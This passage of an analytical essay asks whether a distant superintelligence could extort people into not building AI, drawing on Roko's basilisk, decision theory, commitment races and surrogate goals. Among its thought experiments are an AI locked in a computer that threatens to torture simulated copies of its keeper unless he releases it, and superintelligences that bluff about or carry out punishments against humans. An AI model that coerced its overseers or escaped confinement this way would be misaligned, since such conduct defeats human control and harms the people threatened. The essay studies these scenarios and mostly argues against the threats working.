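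Replying to the post, Wei Dai suggested that most of the minds involved might be unaligned AIs that other civilizations had created by accident. Another commenter expected aggressive expanders to dominate, because they would control the most resources. Both replies weaken the assumption that this society's rules would resemble ordinary human decency, but neither gives its members a particular reason to punish people who build AI.

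### What kind of civilization it is

An expansive civilization has the clearest reason to see a new AI as a competitor. Even one that didn't need more space might claim it to keep others out. But it would expand regardless of what we built, so not building an AI wouldn't make us safer.

A quiet civilization might have already grown as much as is useful to it. The science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem imagined advanced societies withdrawing into their surroundings until they were hard to distinguish from nature. Such a society wouldn't want our resources and might not object to a modest AI, although it could object to one that expanded into its territory.

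Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have proposed that some civilizations might be asleep. Computation takes less energy in a colder universe, so a civilization could compute far more by waiting billions of years before using most of its resources. It would have strong reasons to object to an AI that used them up in the meantime, and to post guards, since it couldn't respond to a theft in time while asleep.

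An indifferent civilization would neither help nor hinder us. Others might stay away on principle. The futurist John Smart has suggested that advanced civilizations value the variety that comes from developing separately, and avoid sending messages because these would make younger civilizations more alike. Frightening a young civilization out of building AI would also reduce that variety.

A wary civilization fits the counterargument best. It would fear detection and want fewer dangerous neighbours, but an attack might reveal its location. It would avoid that risk if it could deter us without sending anything.

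Nobody knows how common these kinds of civilization are. Hostility to rivals is easy to imagine in an expansive, sleeping or wary civilization, but only the wary one has an obvious use for a threat it never announces.

### When a threat would be the best method

A superintelligence that objected to a rival would have reason to threaten the rival's builders only if a threat seemed better than its other options. It could send probes to stop the rival early, or let somebody build the rival and then bargain with it. It could also do nothing, which would be sensible if the rival was unlikely to become a serious problem.

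A being close enough to punish the builders could often stop the project easily. A machine hidden in the solar system might damage the factories that make the chips, or corrupt the AI's code without anyone realizing why the project had failed. If it relied on a threat instead and somebody ignored it, the machine would face a rival and also have to punish people.

Suppose this being would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values if a rival were built, while sabotage would use up 1 unit and always work. A threat that deters builders 90% of the time leaves a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units to the rival and 1 more to carrying out the punishment, for an expected loss of about 100 units. The threat would have to work more than 99.9% of the time to do better than sabotage.

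The being could also threaten everyone and sabotage anyone who went ahead. With the same numbers, it would use 2 units of effort in 10% of cases, an average of only 0.2 units. A threat can therefore usefully add to prevention. But it saves effort only if people know about it, and a being near enough to sabotage a data centre is also near enough to send them a message.

Bargaining becomes more attractive when a rival has something to offer. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI on Earth that is far stronger than humans and cares nothing for their welfare. Even if humans have nowhere to flee, a patient AI leaves them part of what they produce, because taking too much would reduce what it could take later. If the AI has no long-term stake in humans, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it compensates them in advance.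 An older superintelligence might treat a younger one similarly, letting it grow and collecting a share of what it produces. Thompson's reasoning requires the weaker party to produce something the stronger one can collect, so it applies poorly across billions of light-years. It also fails if the older superintelligence fears that the younger one will soon be strong enough to refuse to hand over a share.

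A threat makes the most sense for a superintelligence that can punish people for building a rival but can't stop them from building it. Distance could put it in that position, but distance often removes the motive too, because a superintelligence has little to fear from an AI that can never reach it. It would then need some other reason to care about what happens here.

The exception is a being too far away to interfere now but close enough to meet our AI later, like the expanding civilizations in the model by Hanson and colleagues. Such a civilization would have a motive to prevent a competitor but could not stop anyone from building one this century. Its only way to influence us today might be a policy of simulating the builders, perhaps from records our AI had kept, and punishing them.

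A simulator that chose not to interfere would be in a similar position. Bostrom adds that it might still hope we make certain decisions, and might later regain its freedom to act, much as some religions hold that God leaves people free during their lives and judges them afterwards. Such a being could punish builders after they died without having interfered with their work.

A superintelligence that was simulating us would have little reason to fear a rival AI, since it could switch the AI off. It would have to object for some other reason, such as the computing power required. Bostrom points out that delaying superintelligence might save computing power if the simulation is due to end on a fixed date, but use more if it is due to end when somebody builds a superintelligence.

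## Can a threat work when no message passes between the parties?

Suppose a gangster plans to smash a shopkeeper's windows unless she pays him $1,000 a month. The threat can change what she does only if she learns of it, knows what he wants, and believes he will carry it out. He can meet the first two conditions by putting a note through her door, and the third by smashing a few windows elsewhere on the street.

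All of this is harder for a distant superintelligence that sends no message. People on Earth would have to come up with the threat themselves and guess what the superintelligence demanded, and they might guess wrong. It also couldn't build a reputation. Broken windows frighten the other shopkeepers because they can see them, but nobody here would find out if a being in another galaxy punished simulations of people who had built an AI.

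### Why punish after the fact?

The builders would have built their AI before the superintelligence could punish them. Like Roko's AI, the superintelligence would have no reason under causal decision theory to punish them for a choice they had already made.

Unlike Roko's AI, a distant superintelligence may be very old, but its age doesn't help it threaten people who can't observe its commitments. It could have bound itself to punish builders a billion years ago, long before anyone on Earth faced the choice, perhaps by setting up a machine to do it automatically. Causal decision theory often recommends binding yourself in advance. If the gangster hires an enforcer whom he can't call off, the shopkeeper has more reason to pay, but only because she hears about the enforcer. A commitment that nobody on Earth can observe has no effect on Earth, so the superintelligence has no more reason to make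 it than to carry it out.

Logical decision theories might supply a reason, because they also take into account the link between what an agent does and what others accurately predict it will do. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you two boxes, and you may take both or only box A. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only box A, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever box A contains. Under a logical decision theory, you should take only box A, because the prediction depends on how you make decisions.

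The predictor only has to do slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability p, taking only box A is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, while taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is better whenever p is above 50.05%. When one prize is much larger than the other, even a very weak link between the prediction and your choice is enough to change the right choice. But if the predictor filled box A without considering you at all, there is no link, and even an agent that follows a logical decision theory takes both boxes.

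In the distant threat, the superintelligence chooses whether to punish, and the people on Earth try to predict its choice. Even if it can predict them extremely well, a policy of punishing can benefit it only if their prediction depends on what it would really do. They would therefore have to understand a mind more capable than their own.

The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies avoids this difficulty. Each copy knows what the other will do because both face the same choice and reason in the same way. A threat lacks this symmetry because one party decides whether to build an AI and the other decides whether to punish. A human who decides not to build therefore learns very little about what an alien mind does to people who build.

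### What the target would have to know

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces a 2014 Reddit comment in which Yudkowsky made a related argument about Roko's basilisk. An AI that hopes to blackmail you would most like you to believe the threat and give in, without having to use resources to punish you if you don't. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player cooperates because they believe you will cooperate if and only if they do, but you defect anyway.

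To rule out that kind of betrayal, the other player needs very strong knowledge of how you decide. Yudkowsky thought two AIs might have such knowledge if they understood each other well enough and both wanted to cooperate. He thought no human, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. He also asked why anyone would make the effort, when success would only give the blackmailer a reason to carry out its threat. He mentioned other obstacles but didn't describe them, in case somebody found a way around them.

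In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon guesses that a person would want "at least a planet-sized brain" before trying to model an AI in enough detail to make a conditional deal with it. Vaguely imagining a future AI isn't detailed enough. Raemon's guess assumes that the person has to simulate the other mind.

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that distant agents would reach agreement more efficiently by writing arguments or proofs about each other than by simulating each other. If civilization A simulates civilization B, which is simulating A, the computation never ends. One tool for the proof-based approach is Payor's lemma, a short result in logic.

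Let x be the statement that two agents both cooperate, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove that □x implies x. Their rules then guarantee that

□(□x → x) → x

Suppose x is provable. Then "□x implies x" is provable too, because any statement implies a true one. By their rules, the agents will then cooperate, which makes x true. We have now proved that if x is provable, x is true. A proof of this makes the agents cooperate, so x follows. Each agent can therefore be sure that the other will cooperate, without simulating it.

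The proof removes the need for an enormous brain, but it assumes that both agents follow the rule. An agent that could read the other's program might be able to confirm this, but a human thinking about an unknown superintelligence can't work out by logic alone which rule it follows.

Someone who takes the basilisk seriously could reply that a human doesn't need to model most of the superintelligence's mind. The reasoning behind the threat takes only a few steps, and a human can follow all of them. If the superintelligence follows the same steps, the human may have modelled enough of its mind for the threat to work.

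But the superintelligence could also go through those steps and reject the conclusion. To predict human behaviour, it might work out what a frightened human would expect of it, and then decide that punishing people was a waste of resources. Following an argument for punishment doesn't tell the human whether the superintelligence acts on it. If a further step defeats the argument, a superintelligence is more likely than a human to find that step.

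These obstacles come from the limits of human minds, so they may not protect a superintelligence built on Earth. In a comment on Raemon's post, Wei Dai agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but he was "pretty worried" about what would happen after AI was developed, since an AI might understand distant minds well enough to be threatened by them. By then it would be too late to deter the people who had built it.

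### When is punishing better than bluffing?

Another commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* didn't see why the target needed such strong knowledge. Perhaps real torture would make people slightly more likely to cooperate, and that would be enough to justify the resources it used. This is a good objection, and whether it succeeds depends on how much cooperation would increase and how many resources the torture would use.

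Suppose the superintelligence would lose V if people built the rival, and that punishing them would cost it c. Let b(real) be the chance that they build the rival if it would really punish them, and b(bluff) the chance if it wouldn't. A superintelligence that really punishes builders has an expected loss of b(real) × (V + c). One that bluffs has an expected loss of b(bluff) × V. Really punishing is therefore better only if

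V × (b(bluff) − b(real)) > c × b(real)

The left side is the value of the extra deterrence from the threat being real, and the right side is the expected loss from carrying it out.

The gangster has to do something to bluff, such as write a note, but the distant superintelligence doesn't, because the people on Earth have imagined the threat for themselves. So b(bluff) is the chance that they build the rival if the superintelligence ignores them. That chance may already be lower because they have thought of the threat, but the superintelligence gets that benefit without doing anything.

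Suppose V is 1,000, c is 1 and b(real) is 0.89. If b(bluff) is 0.90, the left side is 10 and the right side is 0.89, so punishing is worth 9.11 more than bluffing. If the target can't tell a real threat from a bluff, b(bluff) is also 0.89. The left side is then zero, and punishing is worth 0.89 less than bluffing.

The break-even point is much closer to the second case than to the first. The superintelligence gains by punishing if a real threat lowers the chance of building by more than 0.00089 (0.089 percentage points) compared with a bluff. If punishing took a lot of resources, the superintelligence would have no reason to punish a target with only a modest ability to spot a bluff. With c at 500 and b(bluff) at 0.90, for example, a real threat would have to bring the chance of building below 0.60.

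Punishing the builders could take very little of a superintelligence's computing power. Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so if a rival would deprive the superintelligence of one such computer for a billion years, it would lose about 3 × 10⁵⁸ operations. If the punishment used 10³⁶ operations, Bostrom's upper estimate for simulating all the thoughts that humans have ever had, and b(real) were still 0.89, punishing would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of building by more than about 3 parts in 10²³.

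When punishment takes so few resources, Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if humans have almost no ability to tell a real threat from a bluff, rather than just being bad at reading alien minds.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has defended a similarly strong claim, though about promises rather than threats. He did so in an imaginary dialogue about whether an AI that had taken over might honour a bargain to leave humanity a single star system. A star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources the AI could reach, so keeping its word might be worthwhile if there were even a tiny chance that humans had based their decision on whether it would. The other speaker asks whether the AI could really push that chance below 10⁻²⁴, and Soares answers that it could. A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion of acausal threats recalled the exchange as being about punishment, with Soares replying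 "Flatly: yes."

A probability of 10⁻²⁴ is about the chance of getting 80 heads in a row with a fair coin. Soares thinks a superintelligence could gather evidence that strong by devoting a star's worth of resources to studying how humans think. It might scan their brains, or see from their records that they had never examined the parts of its mind that would have revealed its plans.

A target whose guess is unrelated to the truth is different from one who has a faint idea of it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that builders will be punished, and would think so whatever the superintelligence intended. This person might be frightened enough to stop work on an AI, but their b(real) and b(bluff) are equal, so their fear gives the superintelligence no reason to punish anyone.

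A simulator could test whether such a threat works by running the same simulated Earth twice and punishing the builders after they died in only one of the runs. People deciding whether to build would see the same things in both runs. The same people would therefore build the same AI, and the simulator would gain nothing from the resources it used on punishment.

A superintelligence that knew humans only as a likely kind of alien might be less certain about them than Soares's AI is. It couldn't scan anyone's brain, and might leave a one-in-a-billion chance that humans could somehow detect its intentions. If punishment took as few resources as in the example above, that chance could be enough to make a real threat worthwhile, provided that people who detected the threat would be less likely to build a rival AI. They might instead build one faster to defend themselves.

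This uncertainty matters less if the superintelligence punishes particular people. To do that from a distance, it has to simulate them, and a simulation detailed enough to suffer should also reveal whether the person understood the superintelligence well enough to detect a bluff. It could then punish only those who did. Soares similarly imagines an AI that hides a password in its own mind, honours bargains with anyone capable of finding it, and cheats everyone else. If no human could detect a bluff, a superintelligence could keep its threats credible to other superintelligences without ever punishing a human.

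### Threats through simulated copies

A builder who doesn't care about simulations can ignore the threat described so far, in which the superintelligence would hurt a simulation of them. Another version of the threat makes the builder unsure whether they are the real builder or the simulation.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described a thought experiment about an AI locked inside a computer. The AI tells its keeper, Dave, that if he doesn't let it out, it will make several million conscious copies of him, put each in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture every copy that refuses to release it. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

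The philosopher Adam Elga has defended the reasoning that makes this threat frightening. In his example, a villain called Dr. Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, so he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. By the same reasoning, if there are several million copies of Dave, he should be almost certain that he is one of them.

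People have also proposed using copies against AI. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. In the version Matolcsi defends, humanity's descendants in worlds where things went well would simulate AIs that had taken over in other worlds, and reward those that spared their creators. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations might spare humanity in the hope of a reward. Matolcsi regards this as an offer rather than a threat. Running the simulations, rather than only promising rewards, could also persuade an AI that had little interest in acausal trade.

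The same is true when the target is a human. If Dave is a copy, refusing to release the AI will cause him to be tortured, so even causal decision theory gives him a reason to obey. He doesn't have to care about any simulation other than the one he might be.

An argument posted on LessWrong applies the idea to a distant being, and tries to avoid Yudkowsky's objection by putting an alien in charge.

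1. Somewhere in the multiverse, an alien of ordinary intelligence controls an obedient superintelligence.
2. It has the superintelligence simulate other branches of reality, and in one of them it sees a person who has thought of this very possibility.
3. It decides to make a huge number of copies of that person and torture them if they don't do what it wants.
4. The person can't tell whether they are one of the copies, so they have a reason to obey.

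An alien that wanted no competitors could use the copies to stop people from building an AI. Humans can't model a superintelligence, but according to the argument they might be able to model the alien, since it isn't much cleverer than they are. A further claim is that some alien is certain to do this in some branch if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

One reply was that the alien's mind may be easier to model than a superintelligence but still far too hard for a person to model. People often fail to predict each other, and they know nothing about this alien. The author partly agreed, and added that the person would also have to model the alien watching them. Putting the alien in charge may not help much anyway, because it could ask its superintelligence whether torturing the copies would achieve anything. If bluffing would take fewer resources, the superintelligence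 should be able to tell the alien so.

The alien also can't pick out a particular person in our branch, because the branches exchange no signals. At best, its superintelligence could work out what sorts of people probably exist and simulate some of them. A few of these simulated people might happen to have exactly the same experiences as someone here.

Whether you are probably a copy also depends on how the number of copies compares with the number of ordinary people who have the same experiences, across all of reality, so it isn't enough for such an alien to exist somewhere. Suppose that for every billion worlds containing someone like you, one alien makes a trillion copies of you. The copies then outnumber the originals by 1,000 to 1, and on Elga's reasoning you are probably a copy. If there is only one such alien for every 10¹⁵ worlds, the originals outnumber the copies by the same ratio.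 Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether both are far too high. But if the copies were in the majority, a person would have good reason to take that into account.

Copies are also expensive, because the alien has to run them before it knows whether they will obey. If r is the cost of running them up to that point, carrying out the plan is better than doing nothing only if

V × (b(bluff) − b(real)) > r + c × b(real)

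Suppose the alien makes ten copies, and each takes 0.5 units to run and 1 unit to punish. With V at 1,000 and the chances of building still 0.90 and 0.89, the left side is 10 and the right side is 13.9. The 0.01 difference in probability is enough to justify punishing one simulation but not ten. More efficient computation would reduce the units needed for both running and punishing, but the alien would still gain nothing unless people on Earth could tell whether it was making the copies.

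Dave and Dr. Evil both know much more than the person in the distant case, because somebody has told them about the copies and what they must do to avoid torture. In the distant case, the original person can't receive a message from the alien, so an exact copy of that person can't receive one either. If the alien sends the copies a message, their situation no longer matches the original's. A copy who receives it learns that they are in a simulation, and may then face an ordinary threat from whoever is running it. The original still hears nothing and has no new reason to stop building.

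## Can the target defeat the threat by refusing to give in?

People make threats because they expect them to work. If a gangster knows that a shopkeeper will never pay, even if he smashes her windows, he has no reason to threaten her or to smash them. So an agent that is certain to refuse should receive no threats, as long as others can see that it will refuse.

Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2010 reply to Roko. He thought it obvious that an agent should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail, though he admitted he couldn't yet prove it formally. He also suggested that a friendly AI should undo whatever frightened people had done for a blackmailer, so that the blackmailer would gain nothing even if someone gave in.

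A small game shows how refusal works. As before, suppose that a distant superintelligence would lose 1,000 units if people built a rival, and 1 more if it punished them. The builders would gain 10 units from their AI and lose 100 if punished. Suppose also that they can tell a real threat from a bluff, though the superintelligence would find this hard to arrange. Each cell gives the superintelligence's result first and the builders' second.

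| | Builders give in to threats | Builders never give in |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence threatens** | 0, 0 | −1,001, −90 |
| **Superintelligence does not threaten** | −1,000, 10 | −1,000, 10 |

If the superintelligence can predict the builders' policy, it will threaten those who would give in, because doing so saves it 1,000 units. It will leave the others alone, because it would lose an extra unit by threatening them and the rival would exist anyway. Builders who would refuse therefore get 10, and those who would give in get 0.

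But refusing looks worse if the builders treat the superintelligence's choice as settled. If it has made a threat, they get 0 by giving in and −90 by refusing. If it hasn't, they get 10 either way. Refusal helps only by making the threat less likely, and when no signal passes between the two sides, that effect doesn't count under causal decision theory, though it can under logical decision theories. So the theories under which the superintelligence might have a reason to punish people can also give those people a reason to refuse.

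### Telling a threat from an offer

A target that accepts trades and ignores threats needs a way to tell them apart. The difference depends on the baseline (what would have happened otherwise) rather than the wording, since "I'll pay you $10 if you help" and "I'll keep your $10 unless you help" can describe the same arrangement.

LessWrong users have proposed identifying threats by asking what the other party would do if it had no hope of influencing you. If it plans to do something worse for itself than that, purely to change your behaviour, it is threatening you. By this test, a bank that repossesses a house after missed mortgage payments is not making a threat, because it wants its money back and would take the house anyway. A borrower who ignored the bank's letters on principle would still lose the house. The gangster is making a threat, because breaking windows is useful to him only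 as a way to make people pay.

By this test, an alien civilization that planned to destroy any AI entering its territory might not be threatening anyone, because it would be protecting its resources. An AI's builders would be foolish to ignore that danger. A superintelligence that simulated dead builders to hurt them would be making a threat, because the punishment would serve no other purpose.

The distinction also explains why a target can refuse threats and still bargain. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages other people to extort you, whereas a successful bargain doesn't encourage them to harm you. Carrying out a threat can make a threatener's later threats more credible, but the same article says it would probably hurt the threatener's reputation in most cases.

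The test does not always separate deterrence from extortion. Suppose a bank announces that it will blow up its own vault if anyone tries to rob it, and a robber announces that he will blow up the vault unless the bank pays him. Most people would call the bank's threat deterrence and the robber's extortion, but both plan to act against their own interests to influence the other. A superintelligence might likewise see its threat against people building a dangerous rival as deterrence.

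A superintelligence could also rewrite itself to enjoy punishing builders, so that it would punish them whether or not this influenced anyone. Defenders of refusal reply that the target should consider why the desire exists. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that has come loose from a hillside, but if somebody pushes boulders at drivers because they swerve, swerving encourages more pushing. By the same reasoning, the baseline should be what the superintelligence wanted before it rewrote itself. This rule is sensible, but nobody on Earth knows enough about the superintelligence's history to apply it.

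### Can a person keep the commitment?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if everyone could see everyone else's dispositions, each person would probably benefit from becoming a "threat-ignorer", despite the risks. He reasoned that people who gave in would be at the mercy of anyone willing to carry out a threat.

However, Parfit (2001) argued in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* that it can be rational to become someone who ignores threats but still irrational to ignore a particular threat when doing so would be disastrous. He was disagreeing with a view he attributed to the philosopher David Gauthier, that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that was best to have.

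Parfit also described a way to avoid the temptation to give in. A robber says he will hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to go ahead. The robber sees that no threat will work and can only leave. But people usually can't make themselves immune to threats, and someone who only resolves to refuse may still give in.

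Refusing a distant superintelligence would be much easier than refusing a robber, because nobody is in the room with a gun. A builder who wants to refuse only has to keep working as if they had never thought of the threat. If they stop out of fear, they have given in, even if they say they never would. A public vow adds nothing, because a superintelligence that can predict people would respond to what they do.

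One builder's refusal to give in might not prevent a threat against builders in general, because an AI project needs many people and frightening some of them away could delay it. The superintelligence would still have little reason to punish the builders who refused. It would have to simulate them to hurt them, and it should also be able to learn from those simulations whether fear could have stopped them.

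### Who commits first?

So far we have assumed that the superintelligence chooses its policy after predicting what the builders will do. If it commits itself first, the builders may have to adjust to its policy instead.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) explains the difficulty by considering agents that care only about the future consequences of their acts, and not about how they came to face a choice. Such agents are both "bullies" and "cowards": they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. Both drivers therefore want to do this first, and if they do it at the same moment, both die.

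A commitment to refuse can cause the same disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each think briefly about this problem and then commit to punishing bullies, but have slightly different ideas about what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, each considers the other's demands unfair, and their commitments force them into war. More thought would have helped, but each had a reason to commit before learning much about the other.

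"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to dates, so a superintelligence doesn't commit first just because it is much older than humans. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out his steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver can't see him do it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that an AI might deliberately close the channels through which it could learn of another's commitments, to show that committing early won't influence it. Distance already prevents people on Earth from learning of a remote superintelligence's commitments.

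The superintelligence may commit to the threat without knowing that the builders will refuse. In the game above, let q be the probability it assigns to the builders yielding to a real threat. If it threatens, its expected loss is (1 − q) × 1,001. If it doesn't, its loss is 1,000. Threatening is better whenever q is above about 0.1%, so refusal protects the builders only if the superintelligence is more than 99.9% sure they will refuse. If punishing them lost it 500 units instead of 1, the threat would be worthwhile only if q was above one-third.

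Refusal is also risky for the builders. With the payoffs in the table, it is better than giving in only if it cuts their chance of facing a real threat by more than 90%. That would be harder if an agent punished builders regardless of how they responded. If most dangerous superintelligences were like that, not building would be sensible, just as it is sensible for a driver to swerve around a loose boulder. The builders would be avoiding a hazard that their caution had not created.

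### Attempts to end the race

Yudkowsky thinks that agents get caught in commitment races only if they respond foolishly to someone who has committed. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Suppose a fair split is $5 each and the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so a fair offer would have been better. The deal would still go ahead most of the time, so a disagreement about fairness needn't be a disaster.

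In the game between the superintelligence and the builders, the same method makes a real threat not worth making only if the builders give in less than about one time in a thousand. Randomizing helps when carrying out a threat takes many resources, but when punishment takes few, the builders have to refuse almost every time.

Wei Dai, who has thought about commitment races since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists. Yudkowsky agreed that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem. Kokotajlo has become fairly optimistic that advanced AIs will handle the problem better than humans do, partly because a bully that expects others to have defences should also expect many damaging fights. He still considers it one of the most important problems to work on.

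Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that refusing unfair demands is enough. The policy works if the other side observes it and chooses its best response. But the refuser avoids being exploited by not adjusting to the other side's demands, and the other side may do the same. Each would then be committing blindly, as in a game of Chicken. The policy would also work if all capable agents reasoned alike and so all chose it, but even two agents with the same decision theory might understand the situation differently. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments make this seem more certain than it is.

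DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026) explains why waiting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are dividing a resource. Bob can avoid a clash by looking at Alice's commitments before making his own. But Alice may have instructed her program to demand more from anyone who looks first, since someone who looks is probably willing to adjust. If Bob suspects this, he may prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict.

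Another proposed solution, from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), is for a civilization to commit to never giving in, and to do so before it simulates any potential blackmailer. Within days, the author noticed that the civilization could do better by making an exception for any agent that had committed itself without knowing about the exception. That agent's choice couldn't have depended on the exception, so giving in to it would avoid a fight without encouraging more threats. But then ignorant agents that made early, aggressive commitments would win after all, and the race might begin again.

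An AI that could understand distant minds would need a way to resist their threats. Humans have less need for one, because they can't work out what such minds would do and so are hard to intimidate.

### Making a failed threat less harmful

If refusal can't prevent every threat, the target might at least reduce the damage when someone carries one out. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

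Suppose an AI cares about human welfare and expects other AIs to threaten to torture simulated people. It could adopt an extra goal of preventing something harmless, such as anybody writing out one particular trillion-digit number. When deciding whether to give in, it would treat a threat to write out the number as seriously as a threat of torture, so both threats would have the same chance of success. A blackmailer would prefer to threaten to write the number if doing so took slightly fewer resources than torture. If the AI refused and the blackmailer carried out that threat, nobody would suffer.

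Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general version, the "safe Pareto improvement". A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. It is "safe" if this holds no matter how the parties would originally have bargained, so they don't need to agree on what is fair. Another example is a rule for renegotiation. Two AIs bargain as they otherwise would. If they are about to fight, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept that outcome if their proposals match.

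Such arrangements require trust. In an example from DiGiovanni's 2023 post, a hostile AI refuses to join a procedure that would prevent a war, because it expects a friendly AI to demand more once war is no longer a danger. The friendly AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the parties can verify only afterwards, and finds that in some settings it is computationally hard even to determine whether a safe improvement exists. DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) warns that AIs or their developers might rule out these improvements by making incompatible commitments too early.

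None of this is much help to a person who fears a distant superintelligence. People can't choose to dread a trillion-digit number as much as torture, and a superintelligence that understood them well enough to threaten them would know if they were pretending.

### Norms among many civilizations

A target might not have to rely on its own refusal alone, because other civilizations could refuse too. Andrew Critch thinks people pay too much attention to imagined deals with one frightening mind. A civilization that served a single distant partner could expect a reward only from that partner, but if it did what a great many civilizations would value, all of them might reward it. Those civilizations could also agree to reject certain kinds of deal, much as countries impose embargoes.

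Critch calls the resulting set of shared standards "acausal normalcy". He expects them to include respect for boundaries because every living thing depends on some boundary, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin, and because families have fences and countries have borders. Under such a norm, aliens would need our consent to visit Earth or to send copies of themselves into our part of the universe. Critch also extends the idea to minds, saying that someone you allow to influence your beliefs should give you true and helpful ones.

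Extortion would fit badly with such norms. It wastes resources the parties could have divided, and it gives everyone else a reason to unite against the extortionist. A norm of respecting boundaries might still be a reason to oppose some AI projects, since an AI that spread through other civilizations' territory would violate it. But the norm would most naturally justify stopping the AI at the border, and it doesn't obviously support torturing simulations of the AI's builders.

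Later discussions questioned whether these norms would protect humans. In a LessWrong thread about acausal extortion, one participant accepted that future superintelligences might reach some agreement among themselves but doubted that it would cover us. Humans have moral rules yet let wild animals eat each other, the participant argued, and superintelligences might be just as indifferent to the blackmail of weaker species. A commenter on Critch's post observed that a powerless agent is glad to cooperate to avoid being crushed, while an all-powerful one that knows its position has little to gain from cooperating. Uncertainty about who is strongest would reduce this difference but might not remove it.

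A review of the post added that humans might be too primitive to count as members of this society, or might already have disqualified themselves by how they treat animals. Wei Dai imagined a top tier of superintelligences that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else they can. Critch does not claim that the norms enforce themselves. He doubts that an AI would automatically discover and obey them, and he points out that humans often treat each other badly despite having similar norms.

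## Why is it hard to say how likely any of this is?

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down because it has records of many similar houses. We have never observed a distant superintelligence, so we have no records from which to estimate how often they object to rivals, make threats or carry them out.

We could estimate the probability from a more familiar case, but the estimate would depend on which case we chose. Human empires have often attacked rising rivals, while people rarely take revenge on insects. A distant superintelligence might have ambitions like an empire's, but its power over us might be more like a person's power over an insect. We don't know which similarity matters more.

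Observation doesn't help much either. Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence E on the relative odds of two hypotheses, A and B:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

Let A be the hypothesis that a superintelligence in another galaxy punishes simulations of people who build AI, and let B be the hypothesis that it ignores them. The odds of A against B after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is under A as under B. People on Earth would see the same things either way, so that ratio is 1. Someone who starts out thinking A is a tenth as likely as B will still think so after any number of observations, unless they find themselves in one of the simulations.

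Finding an alien machine in the solar system would make it more likely that something could reach us. If we learned that computers can't have experiences, we could stop worrying about simulated suffering. But neither discovery would show whether a distant superintelligence objects to rivals.

### A chain of guesses

Ignoring any threats that favour the opposite choice, the counterargument holds only if four claims are all true: a distant superintelligence can harm people who build AI here, it objects to their AI, it chooses to threaten them, and the threat works well enough to be worth carrying out.

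Here is how the chance of all four depends on the guess for each:

| Guess for each claim | Chance that all four are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 16 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million |

The guesses are only illustrations, but none is obviously absurd, and the highest result is more than six million times the lowest. Changing the guess for a single claim can make almost as much difference. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view that humans can't understand such minds well enough to be threatened by them might put the chance that the threat works at one in a billion. If they put each of the other three claims at 10%, the result is one in a trillion.

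Multiplying in this way can also mislead. Each guess has to assume that the earlier claims are true, which can change the guess. For example, a superintelligence that strongly objected to rivals might be more likely to use threats. There may also be several routes to the same outcome, such as a simulator or a hidden machine, and their probabilities add up. Anyone can make a claim look improbable by breaking it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability.

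Uncertainty about the guesses also affects the estimate. Suppose someone thinks the 50% guesses and the 1% guesses are equally likely to be right. The average of the two results is about 1 in 32, roughly half the larger result, because the smaller one adds almost nothing. A sceptic therefore has to argue that the high guesses are very unlikely to be right, not just that lower ones are reasonable.

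### One story among many

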